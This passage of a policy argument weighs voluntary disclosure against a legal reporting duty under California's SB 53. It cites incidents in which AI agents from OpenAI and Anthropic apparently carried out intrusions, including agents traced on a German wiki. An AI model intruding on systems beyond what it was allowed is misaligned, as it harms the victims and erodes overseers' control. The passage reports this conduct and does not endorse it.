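The companies' voluntary disclosures are the best evidence for leaving the law unchanged. OpenAI let outside investigators read its transcripts, and Anthropic searched its old test runs and disclosed intrusions that some of the victims knew nothing about. Both companies published far more than SB 53 would have required. A legal duty might have made them more guarded, because lawyers tend to cut a report down to what the law requires. It could also discourage a company from searching its old logs, if anything it found might count against it.

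The record of voluntary disclosure is less reassuring than those examples suggest. OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and it hadn't told the public about the earlier trouble with its agents. Outside researchers traced its agents on the German wiki. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. It is impossible to know how many intrusions other developers have found and not disclosed.

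Disclosure has also become riskier for companies. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI now draws on facts that OpenAI reported. When another company finds an intrusion in its logs, its lawyers will have good reason to advise against reporting it unless the law requires a report.
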